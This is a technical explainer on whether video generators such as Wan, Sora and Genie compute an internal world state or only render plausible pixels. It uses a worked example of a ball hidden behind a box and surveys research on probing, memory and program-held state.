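# Do video generators represent the world they show? World state, pixel rendering and how to test for physics, affordances and intent

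## How video generators work and what the question means

A video generator is a model that produces video frames from noise, usually given a text prompt, a first image or both. Current models make long, detailed clips. For example, Seedance 2.5, which ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) introduced in July, produces up to 30 seconds of video with sound in a single pass. Researchers disagree about whether such a model works out something like a state of the scene (which objects are there, where they are and how they move) and a rule for how that state changes, or only reproduces the look of familiar motion.

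A ball rolls in from the left, passes behind a cardboard box and comes out on the right. It moves at half a metre per second, and the box hides one metre of its path. If friction is small, the ball should reappear two seconds after it vanished, at the same height and in the same colour. To get this right for any ball and any box, a model has to keep track of the ball's existence, position, speed and direction while no pixel shows them. It also needs a rule for updating the hidden ball's state from one moment to the next.

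A model can usually produce a convincing clip of a ball passing behind a box without representing the ball while it is hidden. Objects in ordinary footage often pass behind others and reappear a second or two later, so the model can learn the typical timing and copy the ball's size and colour from earlier frames. Only an unusual scene would distinguish it from a model that tracks the hidden ball, such as one with a much slower ball, a box three times as wide, or a brick at the far end that should stop the ball. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about physics in general. It argues that a model can generate realistic video without representing constant acceleration under gravity or conserved momentum in a collision, as long as the motion is statistically similar to what it saw in training. A model might also represent only part of what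 happens, for example by tracking a hidden ball at constant speed without accounting for the brick.

### From pixels to tokens

Most current video generators share one basic design. *Wan* (Alibaba's Wan Team, 2025), the paper on the open model of the same name, describes this design in unusual detail, so Wan's numbers serve as the example here.

The first component is a variational autoencoder, or VAE: one network that compresses a video into a smaller code and a second network that turns the code back into frames. The code is the VAE latent. Wan's VAE shrinks a clip by a factor of four in time and eight in each spatial direction, and keeps 16 numbers at each position that remains. A five-second clip of 81 frames at 1280×720 pixels holds about 224 million colour values. Its VAE latent has 21 time slots of 90×160 positions, or about 4.8 million numbers. (There are 21 slots because the VAE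 compresses the first frame in space only and the other 80 in groups of four.)

The Wan Team trained this VAE almost entirely for reconstruction. Training mainly penalised differences in pixels and perceptual quality between the original and the reconstruction, and a later stage added a network that penalised unrealistic detail. None of these penalties explicitly measures anything about objects, forces or goals. The VAE then stays frozen while the main network learns.

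Next, the system cuts the VAE latent into small patches, which become the tokens for the main network. In Wan, each token covers two by two latent positions in one time slot, or a square of 16×16 pixels over about four frames. The five-second clip becomes 21×45×80 = 75,600 tokens. A ball 60 pixels wide would overlap perhaps 16 to 25 of them in each slot.

The main network is a diffusion transformer, a stack of layers (also called blocks) that each update a long vector of numbers for every token. They do this mainly through attention, in which each token collects information from other tokens, weighted by learned measures of relevance. Wan's attention spans the whole clip in space and time. Tokens to the right of the box late in the clip can therefore draw on tokens to its left near the start, where the ball went in, and the early tokens can also draw on the late ones.

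### From noise to a clip

The transformer learns to remove noise. During training, the Wan Team takes the VAE latent of a real clip, $Z_1$, draws random noise of the same shape, $Z_0$, and mixes the two:

$$Z_t = tZ_1 + (1-t)Z_0$$

At $t=0$ the mixture is pure noise and at $t=1$ it is the clean clip. The noise level is how much noise the VAE latent still contains, so it falls as $t$ rises. (Some papers run $t$ the other way.) The network receives the mixture, $t$ and the text, and is trained to predict the direction from noise to clip, $Z_1 - Z_0$. The loss is the squared error of that prediction. This method is called flow matching, and the predicted direction is called the velocity, $v$.

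To make a new video, the system starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted velocity:

$$\frac{dZ}{dt} = v(Z,t)$$

A computer cannot follow this curve exactly, so it takes short straight steps. The simplest kind is the Euler step:

$$Z_{t+\Delta t} = Z_t + \Delta t \cdot v(Z_t,t)$$

Suppose one number in the latent is −0.4 in the noise and 1.2 in the clean clip. At $t=0.25$ the mixture is 0 and the true velocity is 1.6. A step of 0.1 moves the number to 0.16, which is the mixture's value at $t=0.35$. After the last step, the VAE's decoder turns the finished latent into frames.

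During generation, the network has to estimate the velocity because there is no clean clip from which to compute it. Since training penalises squared error, the best possible estimate is an average over all the clips that could have produced the current noisy latent, given the prompt. The range of possible clips is huge at the start and narrows as the noise falls, until one particular ball takes one particular path. Denoising might therefore require some knowledge of how scenes behave, because a network that can tell which paths are likely for a half-visible ball will have a lower error than one that cannot. But the loss function does not determine whether the easiest way to lower the error involves anything like a world state.

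The $t$ in the flow equation measures progress from noise to a clean video, not time within the video. In a model like Wan, every frame starts as noise and all the frames become clean together, so an Euler step makes the whole clip a little cleaner but does not move the ball forward. The equation resembles a law of motion, but it describes how the whole clip changes during denoising. If the model has a rule for how the ball rolls, that rule is somewhere inside $v$, in how the network relates tokens from different time slots.

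A separate language model turns the text prompt into a list of vectors that every layer of the transformer can use. Image-to-video versions also take a picture, typically encoded by the same VAE, and generate frames that continue from it. These inputs make it harder to test what the model has worked out beyond what it was given. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an apple that may fall because of something the model has computed about the scene or because the prompt mentioned falling. The ball example has the same problem if the prompt reads "a ball rolls behind a box and comes out the other side". Starting from an image with a neutral prompt makes a cleaner test, though a still image does not fix the ball's speed, so the model can generate motion at different speeds.

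The basic design has stayed the same since Wan. *LTX-2*, an open generator released in January 2026 (HaCohen, Brazowski and colleagues, 2026), adds a second stream for sound with its own VAE, and the two streams exchange information at every layer. The video side still consists of a VAE, tokens, a 14-billion-parameter diffusion transformer and step-by-step denoising guided by a text prompt.

### Activations, layers and noise levels

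Activations are the numbers a network computes at its internal layers for a given input. A video generator runs its entire transformer once per denoising step, so a 100-step run produces 100 sets of activations, each with a vector for every token at every layer. The ball's position might be easy to read from the middle layers at a moderate noise level, but missing from the first layer or the first few steps. Esmati and colleagues therefore recorded activations at every layer and every step of a 100-step path. They read these activations with probes, which are small models trained to predict a known quantity from another model's frozen activations.

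Much of the evidence on this subject comes from video encoders, which turn video into representations and don't generate video. Two that come up often are VideoMAE and Meta's V-JEPA. VideoMAE learns by predicting the missing pixels in a clip that is mostly hidden. V-JEPA also trains on clips with hidden parts, but it predicts an abstract representation of those parts instead of their pixels. An encoder processes a clean, real clip in one pass, usually without any text, so its activations are much easier to collect and interpret than a generator's. But V-JEPA is trained by prediction, so results about it show that a network can learn something about motion from video alone, and separate experiments are needed to test whether denoising teaches the same thing.

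### Two meanings of "latent"

The word "latent" causes confusion because researchers use it for two very different things. In work on video generation, it nearly always means the VAE latent, the compressed code described above. In robotics and reinforcement learning, a "latent state" is a model's internal summary of its surroundings, which the model updates as things happen and uses to predict what comes next. That summary is meant to capture what is more clearly called the world state, the set of variables about a scene that is enough, together with any outside action, to predict what happens next.

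The hidden ball shows how a VAE latent differs from a world state. While the ball is behind the box, the frames show only the box, so the VAE latent doesn't have to hold any information about the ball. The world state still has to include the ball's position and velocity, because they determine when it will come out. The VAE latent also has to preserve the grain of the cardboard, which the world state can omit because it doesn't affect where the ball goes. Engineers build a VAE latent into every generator of this design, but they don't build in a world state. If a generator has one, the transformer learned to compute it, and it would have to be encoded in its activations.

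### The Sora claim and what depends on it

The current dispute goes back to February 2024, when OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* presented Sora, a diffusion transformer that could produce up to a minute of video. OpenAI called the scaling of such models "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". It pointed to people and objects that persisted while hidden from view, brush strokes that stayed on a painter's canvas, and a burger that kept its bite marks. Sora had no built-in assumptions about objects or three-dimensional space, and OpenAI attributed these results purely to scale.

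The report also acknowledged that objects persisted "often, though not always", that glass did not shatter properly, and that things sometimes appeared from nowhere. A bigger weakness is that OpenAI only showed sample clips and described them. It measured no physical quantity and published nothing about Sora's activations, so the report could not show whether Sora tracks a person who is hidden from view or is just good at redrawing the same person afterwards.

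"Simulator" was a strong word, because an ordinary simulator stores a state and updates it by a rule. The term "world model" implies something similar. Wang and colleagues trace it from the psychological idea that people run a small-scale model of reality in their heads, through control theory, where engineers picked the state variables by hand, to reinforcement learning, where an agent can practise inside a learned model before it acts. They call most large video generators "stateless" because the models keep a record of what has been seen but have no separate variable for the state of the world. This label describes the architecture, and the transformer could still compute such variables while generating a video.

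In *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2026) describe the dispute as a choice between world models that discover the laws of physics and sophisticated pixel predictors that achieve realism without them. In *Sora 2 is here* (2025), OpenAI compared the first Sora to GPT-1, its early language model, and said its team had since been working toward world simulation. The company withdrew the Sora product in April 2026, although The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* suggests it may return.

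By then other companies were building robot controllers on top of video generators. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter controller derived from a model trained mostly on video, and Runway's *Praxis-1* also uses video pretraining to control real robots. The field calls these world action models because they predict both how the scene will change and what the robot should do. The approach is attractive because video is plentiful and recordings of robots at work are scarce, so a model that has learned from video how things move should need fewer robot demonstrations.

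That only works if the predicted motion is right. Chen (2026), in *Video Prediction Policy 2*, reports that existing world action models often predict motion wrongly in unfamiliar settings, which leads to wrong actions. Chen attributes this partly to general video models never having been optimised for handling objects, and partly to the action component being added carelessly, which damages what the video model had learned. With more training on captioned manipulation videos and changes to the design, the system's success rate was 18.5 percentage points above the strongest alternative on real-world ALOHA robot tasks it had not trained on. This gain is useful but doesn't settle the dispute, because either better tracking of the scene or wider coverage of familiar motions could produce it. The two explanations predict different results for a scene unlike anything in the new training videos.

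Planning also requires comparing the predicted results of different actions. If a robot is choosing whether to push a cup left or right, the comparison is useless when the generator returns an equally good-looking video of success for both. Cai, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *What-If World* that what matters for driving and robot manipulation is whether a model's output changes when its input changes, which one good-looking video cannot show. For the ball, the test would be to put the brick in its path and see whether it still rolls out from behind the box.

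## World state, transition function and renderer

Control theory, the engineering of steering machines and processes, has a standard way to separate what drives a system, such as the hidden ball's position and speed, from what a sensor records. This separation gives exact meanings to the terms world state, transition function and renderer.

### The equations

The standard form is

$$\dot{x} = f(x,u), \qquad y = g(x)$$

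Here $x$ is the state, $u$ is any outside input, $\dot{x}$ is the state's rate of change and $y$ is the output a sensor measures. *State-space Models* (Frazzoli, 2011) defines the state at time $t_1$ as the information needed, together with the input between $t_1$ and $t_2$, to uniquely predict the output at any later time $t_2$. For the ball, $x$ holds its position and velocity, $u$ might be the push of a hand, and $y$ is the camera image.

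Video arrives in frames, so learned models use steps instead of a rate of change. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, $O_t$ is the frame at moment $t$, $A_t$ is the action and $S_t$ is the state. (This $t$ counts moments in the scene, unlike the $t$ of the flow equation.) With $h$ for the step that works out the state from the frames so far, the learned form is

$$S_t = h(O_{1..t}), \qquad S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_t), \qquad O_t = g(S_t)$$

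The function $f$ is the transition function and $g$ is the renderer. The function $h$ performs state estimation, which is necessary because a model receives only frames, never the state. In classical control, engineers derive $f$ from known physics, whereas a learned model uses neural networks for all three functions, and its $f$ often returns a probability for each possible next state instead of a single next state.

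A renderer also needs a viewpoint. The camera's position can be one of the variables in $S_t$, but treating it as a separate input is cleaner because one state can then produce any number of pictures. Suppose one camera films the ball from in front of the box and another from behind it. At the same moment, one frame shows the ball and the other doesn't, but both are rendered from the same state, which changes according to a single rule.

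The world state, transition function and renderer don't have to be three separate pieces of software. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) make the same split in their October survey, *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness*. They call it a functional decomposition, which doesn't imply separate networks or a physical state that anyone can read out.

### The hidden ball in numbers

Put the left edge of the box at 0 metres and the right edge at 1 metre, and film at 25 frames per second. At 0.5 metres per second, the ball moves 0.02 metres per frame. If its position is $p$ and its velocity is $v$, the transition function is

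$$p_{t+1} = p_t + 0.04\,v_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t$$

The renderer draws the ball when $p$ is below 0 or above 1, and otherwise draws only the box. For simplicity, the ball is a single point. We can add the brick by placing it at 0.8 metres and extending the rule so that $v$ becomes 0 when the ball gets there. The state must then include the brick's position too.

| Frame | Ball's position and velocity, no brick | Picture | Ball's position and velocity, brick at 0.8 m | Picture |
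|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10, 0.5 | ball on the left | −0.10, 0.5 | ball on the left |
| 5 | 0.00, 0.5 | box only | 0.00, 0.5 | box only |
| 30 | 0.50, 0.5 | box only | 0.50, 0.5 | box only |
| 55 | 1.00, 0.5 | box only | 0.80, 0 | box only |
| 60 | 1.10, 0.5 | ball on the right | 0.80, 0 | box only |

The renderer draws the same picture in all 51 frames from frame 5 to frame 55, although the position changes in every frame. The two versions of the scene start to differ at frame 45, when the ball hits the brick, but their pictures don't differ until frame 56.

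State estimation is easy at the start. Frame 0 gives the ball's position but not its speed, so a ball moving at 0.25 metres per second would look identical. Frame 1 shows the ball at −0.08, and the difference between the two frames gives the velocity. Once the ball is behind the box, the frames no longer show its position, so the only way to update the estimate is to apply the transition function.

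### What makes a state sufficient

The defining property of a state is that earlier frames add nothing to the prediction once the state is known:

$$P(O_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t, O_{1..t}) = P(O_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t)$$

At frame 30, the ball's position and velocity (0.50, 0.5) are enough to predict that it comes out of the box at frame 56, and frames 0 to 29 add nothing to that prediction. The picture at frame 30 is not enough, because it shows only the box, and the earlier frames are the only evidence that there is a ball. Position without velocity is not enough either. The choice of variables is partly free, since the ball's last two positions, 0.48 and 0.50, carry the same information as its position and velocity. Two models could therefore both have a state but store it quite differently.

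In practice a model has to summarise what it has seen. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) gives two conditions that such a summary can meet. The first is that the model can compute the next summary using only the current one, the action and the new observation. The second is that the summary predicts the next observation as well as the full history does.

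Even a perfect summary can be uncertain about what happened off camera. If someone put a brick behind the box before filming began, no frame shows it, so the best summary can only give a probability that it is there. *Critiques of World Models* (Xing, Deng and colleagues, 2025) calls a state estimated from observations a belief state, as distinct from the true state. Suppose the probability of a brick starts at 10%. If only a brick could stop the ball, the probability should stay at 10% through frame 55, then jump to 100% if the ball fails to appear in frame 56. A frame that shows only the box can therefore be informative, depending on when it comes.

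However, the complete record of past frames and actions trivially meets both conditions of the definition, and *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) treats that record as a valid information state. Wang and colleagues put large video generators at this extreme, with $S_t$ equal to $O_{1..t}$. Sufficiency alone thus can't distinguish a model that has computed the ball's position from one that has only stored the frames. A model with only the frames still has to find the ball, measure its speed and count the frames since it vanished, whereas a model with the pair (0.50, 0.5) needs only one multiplication and one addition to get the next step. So the claim that a video generator computes a world state is only interesting if "world state" means a compact summary that drops most of what the frames contain and keeps what determines the next moment.

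How much detail a state can leave out depends on what it is used to predict. A renderer, for example, needs the grain of the cardboard to draw the box. Designers can store such details in a fixed part of the state or leave them to the renderer. If they keep the state and the renderer separate, they have to make this choice explicitly.

### Models with a learned state

The first neural models with this structure came from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. The best-known early example is David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018). An autoencoder compressed each frame of a simple video game into a short vector. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, then predicted the next vector from the current one, the agent's action and its own memory. The vector for a single frame couldn't serve as the state because a still image contains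 no velocity, so the memory had to supply the missing information. For one of their games, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the agent entirely on the network's predictions and then moved it to the real game.

The Dreamer systems, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019, train the state estimator, the transition function and the renderer together. Wang and colleagues write the estimator in such models as $S_t = \mathrm{Enc}(S_{t-1}, O_t, A_{t-1})$, which computes the new state from the old state, the new frame and the last action. Dreamer's agent practises on sequences of predicted states, which don't need to be rendered. The renderer matters mainly when the model is being trained, because the error in reconstructing the frames helps determine what the state contains.

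These designs include a variable for the state, $S_t$, but they don't guarantee what it contains. If the training games contain few objects that disappear and return, the network can reach a low error without storing hidden objects in its memory. If it doesn't store them, $S_t$ is not a sufficient state for the ball and the box.

### Programs that hold the state

In 2026 several groups took the state out of the neural network altogether. A game engine or another program stores the state and applies the rules, and a video model turns a rough picture of the result into realistic frames. Fan and colleagues cover more than ten such systems in their survey.

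The clearest statement of the split comes from Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable World Model*, who write one step of the loop as

$$s_t \xrightarrow{F} s_{t+1} \xrightarrow{P} M_{t+1} \xrightarrow{G} I_{t+1}$$

$F$ is the transition function, which an ordinary program carries out. The state lists every entity with its three-dimensional box, attributes such as health, and relations such as hostility. It also contains the rules, which a language model writes from the user's description. $P$ projects the boxes into the camera's view and labels each with an identity, a category and a direction of motion. The program takes the direction from the entity's velocity in the world, not its movement across the image, so a parked car keeps the label "static" when the camera pans past it. $G$ is a video model that draws the frame $I$ from these labelled boxes, $M$. A person behind the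 camera remains in the state and can walk back into view later.

Huang and colleagues compared this system with two interactive video models, LingBot-World-V2 and YUME, on 50 short combat scenes. A separate vision-language model judged the frames. The number of living characters in view was right in 94% of the sampled frames, compared with 41% and 32% for the other two models, and deaths appeared correctly in 98% of cases, compared with 8% and 58%. The comparison is uneven because the other two models received each event only as a change of text prompt, while this system received a labelled box for every character. The results show that explicit state gives much better control, but they don't rule out that the other models have a state of their own, since a model could represent five fighters and still fail to identify which one the prompt refers to.

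*Code World Model* (Chen, Lin and Zhang, 2026) divides the world state into an executable part and a visual part. The executable part holds entities, rules, relations and the history of events, and a program updates it. The visual part holds whatever has to keep looking the same. A video model produces it from the previous visual state and the new executable state. In the paper's example, a player assassinates a city's ruler and leaves. A coding agent (a language model that writes and edits programs) decides what follows and changes the code, which then keeps updating the factions, patrols and trade while the city is off screen. The video model receives the result as a "proxy video" of simple shapes, at a quarter of the final width and height. The evidence so far is sample clips from a model fine-tuned on five hours of gameplay, which show that the interface can work but not how reliably.

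Speed is no longer the main obstacle. In *Matrix-Game 4.0*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) use an engine that draws people as block figures and trees as a cylinder with a sphere. A 5-billion-parameter model derived from Wan then repaints these frames. It runs at 60 frames per second on a single consumer graphics card, and the first frame that reflects a key press appears 112 milliseconds later. However, they had to train a separate model for each game. In *BoxWorld* (2026), the engine updates the boxes in its own loop and publishes the latest state, which the video model reads whenever it is ready, so the scene keeps changing even when nothing is drawing it. *Code Plans, Diffusion Renders* (2026) uses the same division, with several coding agents building the world together.

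### Where the renderer's job begins

In most of these systems, the video model does part of the work of $f$ as well as $g$. When a character in the Programmable World Model is shot, the program changes the character's status and tips over its box. The video model generates the buckling knees and flailing arms, and so determines part of how the scene changes over time. Huang and colleagues chose boxes because it is simple to specify that someone falls and hard to specify every limb. Chen and colleagues likewise leave local motion and physical contact to what the video model learned in pretraining. The line between transition function and renderer can therefore be drawn in different places, and these designs depend on a video model that has already learned something about how bodies move, or at least what their motion looks like.

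A correct state also doesn't guarantee a correct picture. *PROWBench* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, recorded the exact state of 170 simulated episodes and checked whether video models drew what the program specified. It measured placement by overlap, which is the area shared by the correct box and the box around the drawn entity, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. A perfect match scores 1. In one set of five-second clips, models that received a rough video of the scene scored between 0.38 and 0.52, while models that received only a first image, a text and the camera's path scored between 0.30 and 0.35. LingBot-World 2.0, a model in the second group, had the highest rate of correctly depicted events, at 73%, although it often drew things in the wrong places.

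Over 30 seconds, the results were much worse. Entities that left the view and came back scored between 0.05 and 0.13, although the rough video given to the models showed those entities in the right places. The camera's direction was also off by 23 to 42 degrees on average, so the wrong viewpoint probably explains some of the misplacement. In the ball example, the engine would correctly place the ball at 1.10 metres, but the video would show it somewhere else or not at all.

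Fan and colleagues also point out that the geometry doesn't keep invented details, such as the pattern on a curtain, the same when the camera returns to a room. They add that the world can contain only what the program represents. If the program has no rules for fire, a torch can't burn down the house until someone adds the code. A network wouldn't have this limit if it could learn its transition function from video.

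### Can predicting pixels produce a state?

Some of the engineers who moved the state into a program did so because they doubt that a video model will learn one. Zhang and colleagues argue that much of the apparent intelligence of current generators comes from the language models that process the prompt, and that "diffusion acts more like a renderer". They don't test this claim, and their own system can't support it, because they trained its video model to draw what an engine had already worked out. Chen and colleagues argue more specifically that game footage doesn't contain the code that produced it, so a model has to infer the rules from their visible results. Many state changes happen off screen, and some consequences take days to appear, while current models train on clips shorter than a minute. They accept that a capable enough model could in theory learn the rules anyway. Their argument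 is good for events such as the assassination of a ruler, but weaker for rolling balls, because countless short clips show how balls roll in full view.

*A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (June 2026), by World Labs co-founder Fei-Fei Li and her team, sets out a broader scheme that sorts models by what they output. A renderer outputs pixels for people to look at, a simulator outputs state that people and programs can compute with, and a planner outputs actions. (Li's "renderer" is a whole model that produces video, whereas $g$ is only the last step from state to pixels.) Li classes video generators as renderers because such a model "produces what a viewer would see, not what is". For example, the buildings in a generated drone shot may look flawless from above but fall apart when someone tries to drive between them.

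Li holds that the same knowledge of geometry and physics underlies all three functions, and she cites robotics work that uses a pretrained video model to predict actions as a sign that the categories are merging. But she considers simulation the most important of the three, and argues that a model that has mastered only rendering can't perform the other two. Her standard for a state is also stricter than the one in control theory. She requires a complete description of the world, with every object and every property, while Frazzoli requires only what the prediction needs, so a generator could track the ball and still fall far short of Li's standard.

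World Labs, which sells world-modelling products, has a commercial interest in this ranking. Its main product, Marble, generates 3D environments with collision meshes that a physics engine can use, which puts it in the category Li calls the most consequential. The company also has a renderer, RTFM. More fundamentally, the scheme classifies models by their outputs, so it can't show what happens inside them. A video generator is a renderer under Li's definition regardless of what its activations contain.

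Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta before founding AMI Labs, thinks world models shouldn't predict pixels. Peike Li, in *Three world-model fights, one question*, quotes him calling the attempt to model the world by generating pixels "as wasteful and doomed to failure" as an approach the field had long abandoned. Most of what changes in a video is unpredictable and unimportant, such as the flicker of leaves in the wind, and a model that has to get every pixel right uses its capacity on these details. LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, the family to which V-JEPA belongs. It encodes the current frame, predicts the encoding of the next one and compares that prediction with the actual encoding, so it can leave out details it can't predict. LeCun has a financial interest in this approach, since AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in seed funding to build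 world models that don't render.

Xing and colleagues defend prediction that ends in observations. They compare two training losses, where $o$ is an observation, $a$ an action, $o'$ the next observation and $h$ the encoder:

$$L_{\text{latent}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(h(o),a) - h(o') \rVert$$

$$L_{\text{gen}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(f(h(o),a)) - o' \rVert$$

The first loss is a simple form of LeCun's proposal, and Xing and colleagues prove that a useless model can minimize it perfectly. If $h$ maps every frame to the same vector $c$ and $f$ always predicts $c$, the loss is zero, but the model contains no information about the ball or anything else. The second loss excludes this constant solution whenever the data contain at least two different next observations, because one constant picture can't match both. Developers of JEPA models avoid this collapse by adding terms or constraints to the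 training, which Xing and colleagues describe as hard to tune and understand.

The two camps are closer than this suggests. Peike Li observes that both want a model that predicts in a compressed representation, but they disagree about whether it also needs a decoder to turn the prediction into something visible. Xing and colleagues, who propose an architecture in which a decoder grounds the predicted states, do not defend today's video generators either. They classify Sora and Google's Veo as video-generation tools because these produce one fixed sequence and have no explicit state or action.

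Their proofs are also too weak to settle the debate. The collapsed solution exists in theory, but V-JEPA shows that a network trained to predict representations can avoid it in practice. Ruling out a constant picture doesn't rule out every shortcut. A model that copies the last frame with small changes does much better than a constant one but has essentially no state. If $o$ is a single frame, neither loss can produce a model that tracks the ball through frames 5 to 55, because the ball isn't in the input. The encoder needs the earlier frames or a memory of them.

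Even with those frames available, the pixel loss only weakly penalizes a model for losing track of the ball. A ball 60 pixels wide covers about 0.3% of a 1280×720 frame. Losing track of it adds no error during the 51 frames when it is hidden. From frame 56 on, the model gets 0.3% of the picture wrong, or twice that if it also draws a ball where there is none. This supports LeCun's complaint about where the effort goes, because the leaves in the background may account for far more of the error. But losing the ball still carries a small penalty, which recurs in every clip where one object passes behind another.

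## Why a video generator has no separate state to inspect

Even if that small penalty is enough for a video generator to learn to track hidden objects, a researcher who wanted to check would have no obvious place to look. Dreamer keeps its state in a named variable that a program can print at every step, whereas Wan's design doesn't reserve any activations for the state of the scene.

### The whole history as the state

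Dreamer's state has a fixed size, so however long an episode lasts, the model must fit everything it will need later into the same set of numbers and discard most of what the frames contain. Wang and colleagues, whose survey labelled video generators "stateless", call this kind of state explicit. They call the usual arrangement in video transformers an implicit state, in which the past frames, or a selection of them, serve as $S_t$.

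A network with an implicit state doesn't have to compress the earlier frames. To draw frame 56 of the ball and the box, it can read frames 0 to 4 directly, where the ball was visible, and calculate where the ball should be now. It can repeat the whole calculation for frame 57. The video would be correct, but a researcher who examined the tokens for frame 30 might find no trace of a ball, because the model never needed one there.

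### All frames at once

A model like Wan denoises all the frames of a clip together, so it doesn't even have a history while it generates them. Frame 30 is just as noisy as frame 31 at each step, and the ball's reappearance at frame 56 can influence how it rolls in at frame 0. The equation $S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_t)$ computes each state from a settled earlier one, but joint denoising never settles one moment before the next.

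In *Memento*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when generation has to pass through such a point. They fine-tuned a 5-billion-parameter version of Wan on clips of a ball bouncing under gravity, and counted a clip as correct if the ball stayed within two ball radii of its true position in at least 80% of the frames. The model got 81% of the clips right when the 193 frames covered one interval of simulated time, and 29% when they covered four. When a model generated the four intervals in separate passes, each starting from only the last frame of the previous one, success fell to 9%. In one example, the ball lost its motion after the first cut and then moved along the floor in small hops.

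The cause is that each pass starts with only an unchanging instruction and a picture from the previous pass, and a still picture doesn't show velocity. Success rose to 42% when the model also learned to draw a trail behind the ball. The trail's shape reveals the ball's velocity. Cutting the box scene at frame 30 would be worse, since the next pass would start from a picture with no ball in it.

Tian and colleagues blame joint denoising for the single-pass model's trouble with long problems, because frames that depend on an intermediate result start to form before that result is final. Their best evidence is an arithmetic test in which a single pass added five one-digit numbers correctly 7% of the time, and raising the number of denoising steps from 50 to 200 made no difference. Four passes with the running sum written into the picture were correct 93% of the time. The bouncing-ball evidence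 is weaker because the longer simulations also have faster motion in each frame. The single-pass model's 81% on short clips also shows that it can work out a bouncing path without passing a finished result from one moment to the next.

### Layers, tokens and noise levels

Denoising adds a second kind of sequence. The standard procedure carries only the latent from one step to the next, and the network recomputes its activations at each step. Any information about the ball that the network computes at one step must therefore be reflected in the latent, or the network must compute it again.

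Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, watched this happen by decoding the finished clip that the model predicts at each step. In the notation of the flow equation, the prediction is

$$\hat{Z}_1 = Z_t + (1-t)\,v(Z_t,t)$$

For the single number in the earlier example, at $t=0.25$, this gives 0 + 0.75 × 1.6 = 1.2, which is the clean value. A real network only estimates the velocity, so the decoded clip is a guess that changes from step to step. In a maze task, the early guesses showed several routes at once, and all but one faded later. In another clip, a large teddy bear moved in front of a small one, and the small bear's outline remained in the early guesses.

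The researchers inspected 200 examples and found several competing solutions, side by side or overlapping, in 72% of them. They interpret this as a search, but training on squared error should produce such pictures even without one, because an average of three possible routes looks like three faint routes.

Wang, Cai and colleagues also disrupted the denoising process deliberately. Replacing the whole latent with fresh noise at one step cut the score on a reasoning benchmark from 0.685 to below 0.3, while adding noise to one frame at every step did much less harm. They conclude that the model reasons along the denoising steps and not from frame to frame, so it solves the maze across all frames at once. The comparison is uneven, though, because the first intervention wipes out every frame and the second leaves all but one intact. It does show that the network can rebuild a lost frame from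 its neighbours, so no single frame is indispensable.

Early layers responded most strongly to the background, and later layers to the objects in the prompt. In a test with two objects on a blank background, copying the activations of a single layer from one run into another could change which object the model picked out, if the layer was between about 15 and 35 of the 40. The test only covered choosing an object, and following a moving one may depend on different layers.

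Specifying a candidate for the state therefore requires at least a layer, a token (or group of tokens) and a noise level. A five-second clip has 75,600 tokens, so over 40 layers and 50 denoising steps this model produces about 151 million vectors of 5,120 numbers each. The ball's position and velocity are two numbers, and they could be in any of these vectors, in many of them, or only in some combination.

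### Generators that work frame by frame

Interactive generators can't make the whole clip at once, because the user hasn't decided what to do next. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind model that generates 24 frames per second and refers back to a growing record of its earlier output. Its visual memory reaches back about a minute. DeepMind didn't give it an explicit 3D model of the scene, and calls its consistency an emergent capability.

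When a model generates video frame by frame, each frame depends only on earlier ones, and the stored record of those frames is a more natural candidate for $S_t$. In a transformer this record is usually a cache of the numbers that attention reads from earlier tokens, kept so the network needn't recompute them. If the past can affect the next frame only through the cache, then the cache is sufficient for whatever the model predicts. But a full cache grows with every frame. It is the history in another form, and the network can still wait to compute the ball's current position until it's needed.

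When a video generator's record of earlier frames is too short, it visibly fails to keep the surroundings consistent. Oasis, a 2024 imitation of Minecraft, generated each frame from the previous one. Willison (2024) noted in *Genie 2* that looking straight up at the sky or down at the ground was enough to make Oasis replace the surroundings with a new world.

Engineers have tried several kinds of memory between these extremes. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, some models merge old tokens, some keep updating a small buffer, and others, such as WorldMem, look up past frames by camera position. Looking up an old frame works well for a house, but for a rolling ball it returns the ball's old position, which the network still has to update. Models with a recurrent memory are the closest to Dreamer. VideoSSM compresses the distant past into a hidden state, and Recurrent Autoregressive Diffusion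 adds a recurrent network to the diffusion transformer. In these designs a researcher can point to a variable and the rule that updates it, although neither has to represent the ball.

Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, previewed on 27 October 2026, complicates this further because it relies on models from the Gemini family to help keep a simulation coherent. *Google introduces cutting-edge Genie 4 world model* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes DeepMind staff as writing that Gemini continuously observes the scene, breaks goals into steps and checks that each step succeeded. If a character leaves the room and returns in the right hat, the video model may have kept track of the hat, or Gemini may have supplied it. The page also warns that object permanence can drift, more noticeably in longer simulations, and the model supports only about a minute of continuous interaction.

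### Objects that leave the view

The usual test of persistence is to turn the camera away from a moving object and then back. *World Observer* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures into four kinds: the object may stay stuck to the image as the camera turns, never come back, come back frozen where it was last seen, or come back as an "impostor", in a plausible state that doesn't follow from what happened before. A frozen object suggests that the model kept the object but didn't apply the transition function, though a renderer that copied an old frame would produce the same picture.

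Their test clips are 77 frames long, short enough for a model to process in one go, so a failure can't be due to discarded frames. The model didn't properly use information that was available to it.

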